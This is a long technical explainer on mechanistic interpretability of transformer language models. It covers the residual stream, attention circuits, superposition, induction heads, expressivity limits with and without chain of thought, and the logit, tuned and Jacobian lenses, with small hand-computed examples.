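# Interpreting the computation inside language models between prompt and output

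## How a language model gets from a prompt to its next token

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. It takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers one piece at a time by running such a network repeatedly. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the weights, and nobody writes down the steps by which the network gets from a question to an answer.

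Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those steps. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with behavioural evaluation, which compares inputs with outputs and treats everything in between as a black box. Anyone who has a model's weights can record or overwrite every intermediate number, but the hard part is working out what the numbers represent. Nearly all of this research concerns the transformer, the dominant architecture in today's language models, and mostly its decoder-only form, which processes text from left to right.

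### From text to vectors and back

In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin follow the prompt "Michael Jordan plays" through a transformer. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a family of open models, gives a vocabulary of 128K tokens. If each of the three words in the prompt is one token, the model has three positions to work on.

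An embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the vectors for the prompt's three tokens. Each vector is a list of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model in the family, d is 7,168. At this stage the vector for "plays" is the same whether the sentence is about a basketball player or a violinist. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers then add the context. Each layer contains an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time.

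After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With luck "basketball" comes out near the top. A sampling procedure picks one token according to these probabilities.

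### What one layer computes

Most interpretability work describes the layers in terms that come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Each position keeps one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

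where the attention term also draws on the vectors at earlier positions. The stream at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything that the attention parts and MLPs have added so far. What layer 3 writes is still part of the sum at layer 40 unless some layer in between writes its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads and neurons do exactly that kind of clearing up.

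Because the unembedding is a linear map, the logits split up in the same way. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expresses each candidate token's logit as a sum with one term for the embedding, one for each attention head and one for each MLP. The formulas above leave out layer normalisation, as the literature usually does. It rescales the vector before each component uses it, so the sum is exact only when the scale for a given input is held fixed.

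The MLP has the form

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector to a longer list of numbers, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), and $W_2$ maps the result back to width d. Each number that comes out of $\sigma$ is a neuron. The better the residual stream matches the pattern in a neuron's input weights, the more of that neuron's output weights the MLP adds to the stream. Current models often split each MLP into smaller ones, called experts, and run only some of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, every MLP has 384 experts, from which a router selects 6 for each token, and one more that always runs.

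The attention part consists of many heads that work in parallel. A head computes three short vectors at each position, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, by multiplying the residual stream by three learned matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q h_i, \qquad k_j = W_K h_j, \qquad v_j = W_V h_j$$

For position $i$ it compares the query with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at $i$:

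$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key. The restriction to $j \le i$, called the causal mask, prevents any position from receiving information from a later one. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that separate computations, each with its own matrices, determine where a head copies from and what it copies.

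### A head small enough to compute by hand

Suppose the prompt is "Jordan plays", the width is two, and the only candidates for the next token are "basketball" and "piano". The unembedding uses the first number in the vector as the logit for "basketball" and the second as the logit for "piano". The vector for "Jordan" is (2, 0) and the vector for "plays" is (0, 1).

We now add one head whose queries, keys and values are single numbers. The query is the second entry of the vector, the key and the value are both the first entry, and $W_O$ writes the result back into the first entry. At position 2 the query is 1. The keys are 2 at "Jordan" and 0 at "plays", so multiplying the query by each key gives 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The values are also 2 and 0, so the weighted sum is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, and the head adds (1.76, 0) to the stream.

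| At position 2 | Vector | Logit for "basketball" | Logit for "piano" | Probability of "basketball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the head | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| After the head | (1.76, 1) | 1.76 | 1 | 68% |

Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 and its vector becomes (4, 0). The mask blocks information about "plays" from reaching it.

### Two axes, and the loop that generates text

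Information can move up through the layers at one position via the residual stream, and from earlier positions to later ones via attention. Beckmann and Butlin's example shows how the two combine. An attention head copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLPs there combine the two names into a representation of the athlete and add associated facts, including that he plays basketball. Another head then copies this information to the position of "plays", where the model predicts the next token. They present this as a simplified illustration, and a real model spreads the work over many more components.

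After the model produces "basketball", the system appends that token to the text and runs the network for the new position. It doesn't have to rerun the first three positions, because the causal mask prevents a new token from changing anything at earlier ones. The system stores the keys and values from those positions for every layer in the KV cache, and compares the new position's queries with the stored keys. The cache passes much more data to the new position than the text alone does. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links from the first 100 positions to position 101 in Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers with 8 sets of keys and values in each. Every link carries a signal of 128 numbers.

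The store also grows with the text, so long texts take a lot of memory. For a context of one million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro compresses the store to about a tenth of the size of its predecessor's. The Chinese open model Kimi K3 instead uses full attention in 24 layers and a linear variant in 69, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. The linear variant keeps a state of fixed size rather than a growing list.

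The residual stream has changed too. The standard design keeps one vector at each position, while DeepSeek-V4 keeps four in parallel and mixes them at every layer with learned matrices. Attention residuals depart further from the standard design, which adds up all earlier outputs at full weight. With attention residuals, the model computes new weights for those outputs at each point where a layer reads them (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a version that groups layers into blocks. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most existing interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. Much of the evidence about how transformers work comes from models with the standard design.

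Base models and post-trained models both run this loop, but researchers need to distinguish between them. A base model has only learned to predict text. DeepSeek trained the base version of V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. A post-trained model starts from the base model's weights and is trained further to be useful as an assistant. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, using fine-tuning on selected examples and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. It then trained one model to match the specialists' predictions. Post-training of this sort changes the weights but not the architecture, so a finding about a base model may not hold for the assistant built from it.

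### Why the numbers do not explain themselves

DeepSeek-V4-Pro produces four vectors of 7,168 numbers per position at each of its 61 layers. That is about 1.7 million numbers per position, or 1.7 billion for a thousand-token prompt, not counting neurons, keys or values. A bigger problem than the quantity is that a single entry of the residual stream need not mean anything. One could rotate the whole space, make the matching rotation to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model with the same behaviour but different numbers in every slot. Researchers therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis.

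The nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, so the individual axes have a role in the computation. Yet single neurons often respond to several concepts with no evident connection. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

Researchers instead look for directions. An activation (any intermediate vector) is a point in a space with d dimensions, and the idea is that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. In the two-dimensional model above, (1, 0) would be a direction for basketball. The dot product of an activation with the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction strengthens it. The idea is older than the transformer. In word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

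A feature is the unit of representation for a concept. In their survey, Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the concept and causally affects related behaviour. They deliberately don't specify the kind of structure. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features are directions. They treat it as a useful approximation because simple linear classifiers and edits along single directions work for a wide range of concepts, but researchers have also found representations that need several dimensions or a curved surface.

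### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, and language involves far more than 7,168 concepts. The superposition hypothesis is that models store the extra concepts by letting directions overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, with some overlap.

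Five arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, can represent five features. If only feature 1 is active, its dot product with each arrow gives a reading of 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 for each of the two on the far side. The unwanted readings are called interference, and a ReLU with a threshold at 0.31 removes them all, leaving only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both active, each reads 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, reads 0.62. The scheme works only when few features are active at once, which is why sparsity matters so much to the hypothesis.

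Large models have many more dimensions, so they can store more features. Suppose a model has $m$ features, at most $k$ of them are active for any one text, and each must be readable by a dot product, up to a small error. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough, and that far fewer would not be. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling the number active at once requires about four times as many dimensions. Nonlinear methods of reading features would need far fewer dimensions, roughly $k \log(m/k)$.

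Their proof also shows that the direction the model writes a feature in can differ from the direction used to read it out. If "cat" is written as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), the two overlap heavily, but a dot product with (1, −1) picks up "cat" and ignores "happy", and one with (0, 1) does the reverse. Features can be read separately when each reading direction is nearly at right angles to the other features' writing directions.

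This establishes that superposition is possible. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, provide some of the more direct evidence on whether language models use it. They examined the unembedding matrices of four families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, where more than 50,000 tokens are represented as vectors in at most a few thousand dimensions. The vectors overlap, and their average squared overlap shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the width (the number of dimensions), as expected if they spread out about as evenly as the space allows. But these vectors represent tokens at the very end of the network, and abstract concepts in the middle layers could behave differently.

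The usual evidence that features overlap in the middle layers is polysemantic neurons. Barez and colleagues warn against relying on it too heavily, since neurons can become polysemantic even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that related concepts tend to have aligned directions, in ways that match human ratings. On that view, some of the overlap is useful because it encodes how concepts relate.

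### Presence and use

A researcher may find a direction in some layer from which a simple classifier can tell whether a text is about basketball. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In the hand-computed model, the vector at position 2 is (1.76, 1) after the head has run, and its first entry indicates that "Jordan" came earlier. Setting the vector for "Jordan" to (0, 0) before the head runs lowers the probability of "basketball" from 68% back to 27%, so the model uses what the head copied. If the unembedding were changed so that both logits depended only on the second entry, the first entry would still be 1.76 and a classifier would find it as easily as before, but overwriting it would no longer change the prediction. Telling these two cases apart requires an intervention, which means altering an activation and observing the output. The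 result applies only to the inputs and the alteration that the researcher tried, and the model may have other ways to reach the same answer.

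## What the architecture permits and rules out

Some conclusions about a transformer follow from the equations of its layers, so they need no intervention. They hold for every setting of the weights, which makes them more certain than a measurement, but they describe what a model could compute rather than what any given model does.

### The output as a sum over paths

Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that have attention heads but no MLPs, because they could multiply these out completely. Let $t_j$ be the token at position $j$, written as a list with one entry per vocabulary token, 1 for the token itself and 0 everywhere else. With $W_E$ for the embedding matrix, $W_U$ for the unembedding and a single layer of heads, the logits at position $i$ are

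$$z_i = W_U\Big(W_E t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} a^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h W_E t_j\Big)$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives

$$z_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h\sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\,\big(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\big)\, t_j$$

Each term is now a path from one token to the logits. The first path goes through no head and depends only on the current token, so at best it can capture which token tends to follow that one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other path carries information from one earlier token through one head.

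Each path can skip the second layer or go through one of its heads. With 12 heads per layer, a two-layer model has 13 × 13 = 169 kinds of path: one direct, 24 through a single head and 144 through two. A model with 61 such layers would have about 10^68, so nobody can list all the paths of a large model, but many of them may not matter. Elhage and colleagues recorded the attention weights of a two-layer model, ran it again with those weights held fixed, and removed the contribution of all the two-head paths. The model's predictions got only slightly worse, though the researchers expected these paths to matter more in larger models.

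The attention weights $a_{ij}$ depend on the prompt, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens only while the attention pattern stays fixed. MLPs are a bigger obstacle because their nonlinear function doesn't distribute over a sum, so a path that enters an MLP ends there and a new one starts from its output. About two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters are in its MLPs.

### Where a head reads and what it copies

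Written in terms of the residual stream, the score that a head computes for positions $i$ and $j$ before the softmax is

$$\frac{(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{h_i^\top\, (W_Q^\top W_K)\, h_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect an attention head's output only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, called the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads from. $W_O$ and $W_V$ affect it only through the product $W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, which determines what the head adds to the residual stream once it attends to a position. Queries, keys and values are convenient for running the model, but two heads with different queries and keys behave identically if these two matrix products are the same.

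In a one-layer model, both circuits can be written as tables with one entry for every pair of tokens. The QK circuit's table, $W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E$, shows how strongly the first token attends to the second. The OV circuit's table, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, shows how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, according to a summary statistic based on the OV circuit's eigenvalues, meaning that attending to a token made the same token more likely to come next.

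Separating the QK and OV circuits also leads to predictable mistakes. Suppose one head helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the logits for "mind" and "bay". Because the OV circuit has no access to the attending token, the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such unwanted pairs in the weights of their one-layer models.

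A head in a later layer reads a residual stream that already contains the output of earlier heads. That output can change the later head's queries, keys or values. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls these effects Q-, K- and V-composition. V-composition chains two copying operations into what works like a single combined head. Q- and K-composition change the attention pattern itself, allowing patterns that no head could produce from the tokens alone.

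### An induction head, step by step

The best-known product of K-composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the prompt. After "A B C A", it raises the logit of B. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, that attends from each position to the one before it.

1. In the first layer, the previous-token head copies each token's identity one position to the right and writes it in a separate part of the residual stream. Position 2 now holds "B" and also "preceded by A".
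2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at position 4 from the current token, A.
3. Its keys come from the part of the stream that the previous-token head wrote. The key at position 2 therefore encodes A, although the token there is B.
4. The query matches that key, and the head attends to position 2.
5. The OV circuit reads the token at position 2 and raises the logit of B.

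If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, the softmax gives these weights:

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Score against the query "A" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | 5 | 98% |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | 0 | 0.7% |

This mechanism works whatever tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues checked this by giving the model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right positions. A standard one-layer model can't do this because its key at position 2 contains information about B but not about the token before it.

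*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a second version of the circuit in GPT-2 that uses Q-composition. An earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position number, and the later head adds one to that number and attends to the resulting position.

### When induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues investigated how much of in-context learning comes from induction heads. They defined these heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, where the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the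 correct token.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at position 500 than at position 50. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability at position 500 that it does at position 50. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. For large models, this window came perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

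Two things that appear together may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested one themselves: perhaps the models learned at that point to compose layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at once. To test the link they changed the architecture so that each head could blend a position's key with the key before it:

$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

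Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. The blend replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer can form an induction head. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than they did without the change.

They also removed heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. They had no such ablations for their full-scale models. Their own grading of the evidence reflects the gap:

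| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Examples from a large model, with 40 layers, show that some heads that passed the random-token test also did more abstract matching. One head attended to the corresponding word in another language while the model processed a translation. When the model processed lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", another head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category.

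Later work supports the mechanism but weakens the claim about "most". In *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024), Singh and colleagues trained transformers on synthetic data while holding chosen activations fixed throughout training. They traced the sudden appearance of induction heads to three smaller circuits that are all needed, and found that a model's several induction heads add to one another's effect. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt ran the ablations that were missing for larger models. When prompts contained a few worked examples of a task, accuracy depended mainly on a different kind of head, which carries a compact representation of the task. This dependence was stronger in larger models. Many of those heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Accuracy on worked examples and loss at the 500th token are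 different measures, so the two results can both be right, but few people would now explain in-context learning in a large model by induction heads alone.

### Results move only to later layers and later positions

An induction head can't sit in the same layer as its previous-token head, and the reason applies to everything a transformer computes. As the equations in Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, show, a head in layer $\ell$ at position $i$ reads only the vectors that layer $\ell-1$ left at positions 1 to $i$, and the MLP adds nothing from other positions. So

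$$h_{\ell,i} = F_\ell\big(h_{\ell-1,1},\, h_{\ell-1,2},\, \dots,\, h_{\ell-1,i}\big)$$

The vector at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ can influence only vectors at layers above $\ell$, at position $i$ or later. Within a layer, the only component that can use another's output is the MLP, which can use what the attention heads have just written at its own position.

Later positions can use the result of a computation only in layers above the one that produced it, no matter how long ago the model finished it. If the model works something out at position 50 in layer 40, then at position 51 layers 41 onwards can use that result, but layers 1 to 40 can't.

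This can break an inference that has two steps. Take the prompt "The capital of the country that contains Salzburg is". The answer requires Austria as an intermediate result, and then Vienna. In one possible route, an MLP in layer $a$ at the position of "Salzburg" adds "Austria", a head in layer $b$ copies it to the last position, and an MLP in layer $c$ maps it to "Vienna". The ordering constraint requires

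$$a < b \le c$$

Suppose the model stores the link from countries to capitals only in layer 10, and the link from Salzburg to Austria only in layer 20. It can answer "What is the capital of Austria?" because "Austria" is in the prompt, so layer 10 can use it. It can also say which country contains Salzburg. But if the prompt asks for the capital of the country that contains Salzburg, "Austria" appears only after layer 10 has run, and no later layer can turn it into "Vienna". The model therefore gets the question wrong even though both facts are in its weights.

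Training could fix this by storing the capitals a second time in a layer above 20, which would require extra parameters. Experiments that move activations from one layer to another have found errors of this kind. The available depth may also be less than the number of layers suggests, since the vector at each position starts as the current token and must end as a prediction of the next one. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, compared the vectors in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with the vectors for vocabulary tokens. In 1,000 passages, early layers mostly matched the current token, and the switch to the next one came at around layer 17 of 26. Individual tokens switched at different depths, and some layers in between matched neither token meaningfully. Those layers could well hold intermediate results in a form that doesn't resemble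 any token.

The model can get around this constraint by writing out the intermediate result. If it generates "Austria" as a token, the word enters the first layer at a new position, where layer 10 can then use it.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists have derived general limits from this. Barez and colleagues trace questions about such limits to Minsky and Papert's 1969 study of which functions particular neural networks could represent. For transformers, the standard method is to compare the network with a Boolean circuit, a loop-free arrangement of logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output.

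*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, everything a transformer can compute in one pass falls within a class called TC0. The first assumption is that the number of layers and the weights stay the same for all prompt lengths $n$. The second is that each number in the model has on the order of $\log n$ bits, which is roughly the precision a head needs to spread its attention evenly over $n$ positions. TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with $n$, where each gate can take any number of inputs and test whether enough of them are 1. The proof shows that multiplying two of the model's numbers, or adding up $n$ of them as attention does, takes a circuit of constant depth. The model has a fixed number of layers, each with a fixed number of these operations,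 so its total depth is constant too.

This seems to exclude, for example, finding the final order of five cups in a row from a list of $n$ shuffles, each of which rearranges the cups in one of the 120 possible ways. Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as any in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to $\log n$. If NC1 is larger than TC0, no transformer that meets the assumptions can solve the cup problem for lists of every length.

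Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but the theorem about transformers doesn't prove it. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of proofs that an internal OpenAI model had produced by October 7, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none of which includes this separation. The question may still be settled soon. After OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) wrote on November 25 in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. However, proving P ≠ NP would not settle whether TC0 and NC1 differ.

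With lower precision, the limit doesn't depend on a conjecture. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) kept the number of bits of precision constant as the prompt grows. A single pass then stays within AC0, a class of constant-depth circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that such circuits can't determine whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

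### What intermediate tokens add

These limits apply to one pass. When a model generates tokens before its answer, each pass can use the tokens from earlier ones, so the number of steps that can build on each other grows with the length of the text. In the cup problem, the model can write down the order after every shuffle. For each new token, it then only has to find the next shuffle and apply it to the latest order, which takes a fixed number of layers however long the list is.

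Li and colleagues proved more generally that a transformer of constant depth can reproduce any circuit with $T$ gates if it writes $T$ intermediate tokens. Each token records one gate's output, which the model computes by attending to the tokens that hold the gate's inputs. For a prompt of length $n$, the vectors need only on the order of $\log n$ dimensions. But the model may differ for each prompt length, with the circuit's wiring stored in the vectors that mark positions.

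In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) instead required one set of weights to handle inputs of all lengths. Their positive results assume a slightly more general form of layer normalisation than usual, and attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer of fixed depth can compute | Result from |
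|---|---|---|
| None, constant precision | Nothing outside AC0 | Li and colleagues |
| None, about $\log n$ bits | Nothing outside TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) |
| About $\log n$ | Nothing that needs more than about $\log n$ bits of working memory | Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) |
| About $n$ | At least every regular language, which includes the cup problem | Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) |

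In theory, a chain of thought therefore adds little if it is short and a lot if it is long. The theorems concern tokens that carry the results of intermediate steps. Experiments are needed to show whether a trained model's written reasoning does this.

### From possible circuits to trained models

The impossibility results concern prompts that grow without limit, and real prompts can be short enough that the results don't apply. A transformer can combine neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on, rather than processing them one at a time. Ten rounds cover 1,024 shuffles. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, which would allow six per round, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model of that depth solving a list of a thousand shuffles in one pass.

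Proofs that a transformer can perform a computation establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The models that Olsson and colleagues studied had enough layers for induction heads from the start of training, but the heads formed only after billions of tokens. Such proofs also don't identify the circuit a model uses, because different circuits can do the same task, as the two versions of the induction head do.

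The theorems are about getting the right answer on every input, but a model may do well on most inputs by other means. For example, many texts mention Salzburg and Vienna together, so a model could learn to link Salzburg directly to Vienna and complete the prompt about Salzburg correctly without representing Austria at any layer.

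## Reading intermediate states with lenses and probes

A model that correctly completes the prompt about Salzburg may or may not represent Austria before it outputs "Vienna". The most direct way to find out is to record the vectors in its middle layers and try to read them. Probes and lenses read these vectors without altering the computation. They show what information an activation contains, but on their own they can't show that the model uses it.

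### Linear probes

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on recorded activations. To test whether layer 20 distinguishes Python code from JavaScript, one collects the layer's vectors for many snippets in each language and fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p(\text{Python}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

comes out near 1 for Python and near 0 for JavaScript. A cheaper version skips the fitting and takes $w$ to be the mean vector for Python minus the mean vector for JavaScript. Most researchers keep probes linear, because a more powerful classifier might work out the property for itself from other information in the activation.

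A probe needs labelled examples and can only detect a property that somebody thought to look for. A lens turns an activation into a ranking of every token in the vocabulary without needing labels, so it can reveal concepts that nobody expected.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a vector from the middle of the network has the same length as the final one. One can therefore apply the unembedding early. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed this in 2020 under the name logit lens:

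$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm is the model's final normalisation. The method assumes that middle layers store a concept along the direction that the unembedding later reads it from, although only the last layers have to do so. Belrose and colleagues found in 2023 that the readouts are unreliable in early layers and that the method fails altogether on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT (recounted in Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*).

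Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, corrects the vector before unembedding it:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}((I + A_\ell)\,h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. When both are zero, the tuned lens is identical to the logit lens.

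The tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens, but that makes it worse at finding intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens's top token was "red" from layer 38 onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but before layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

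The tuned lens can output an answer before the model has computed it because the lens is trained only to match the model's final output. If activations that contain "Mars" and "colour" usually lead to "red", the lens learns to output "red", even at a layer where the model has not yet computed it. In about the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the offset $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

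### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to measure an effect rather than a correlation. Suppose one changes the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at position $t$ and at later positions. For tiny changes the shift is proportional to the change, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the proportions. The J-lens averages this matrix over many cases:

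$$J_\ell = \underset{x,\;t,\;s\ge t}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}, \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$L$ is the final layer. The mean runs over 1,000 128-token passages $x$ of ordinary text, the positions $t$ in each passage, and the positions $s$ from $t$ onwards. This gives one matrix per layer, and applying the lens at a layer takes one matrix multiplication. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

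The two-number model from the first section shows why the average over prompts matters. The first number is the logit for "basketball" and the second the logit for "piano". Suppose a middle layer stores the idea of basketball as (0, 1). The logit lens reads this as "piano". The later layers move the idea to where the unembedding can find it, but they do other things too, and these differ from prompt to prompt:

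$$J_{\text{prompt 1}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 0 & 5\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{prompt 2}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 4\\ 0 & -3\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{average}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix maps (0, 1) to (2, 5), which still reads as "piano". The average matrix maps it to (3, 1), which reads as "basketball". The effects on "piano" were specific to each prompt and cancelled out in the average, while the effect on "basketball" appeared for both prompts and remained. The averaged result represents what the activation would tend to make the model say across many contexts.

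The average over later positions matters because models often retrieve facts before using them. After "Michael Jordan", a model may already represent basketball at the position of "Jordan", although the next word is much more likely to be "plays". A lens that covers only the next token is unlikely to connect that activation with "basketball". In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked him to write, Nanda (2026) points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in the quantitative tests, so most of the improvement came from including future tokens. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the released code sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. If all pairs of positions count equally, this changes $J_\ell$ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes.

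Nanda also explains why derivatives work better here than regression. A regression from middle to final activations captures whatever the model usually goes on to compute from a concept. The Jacobian measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to trigger those later computations, so it stays closer to what the activation contains at that layer.

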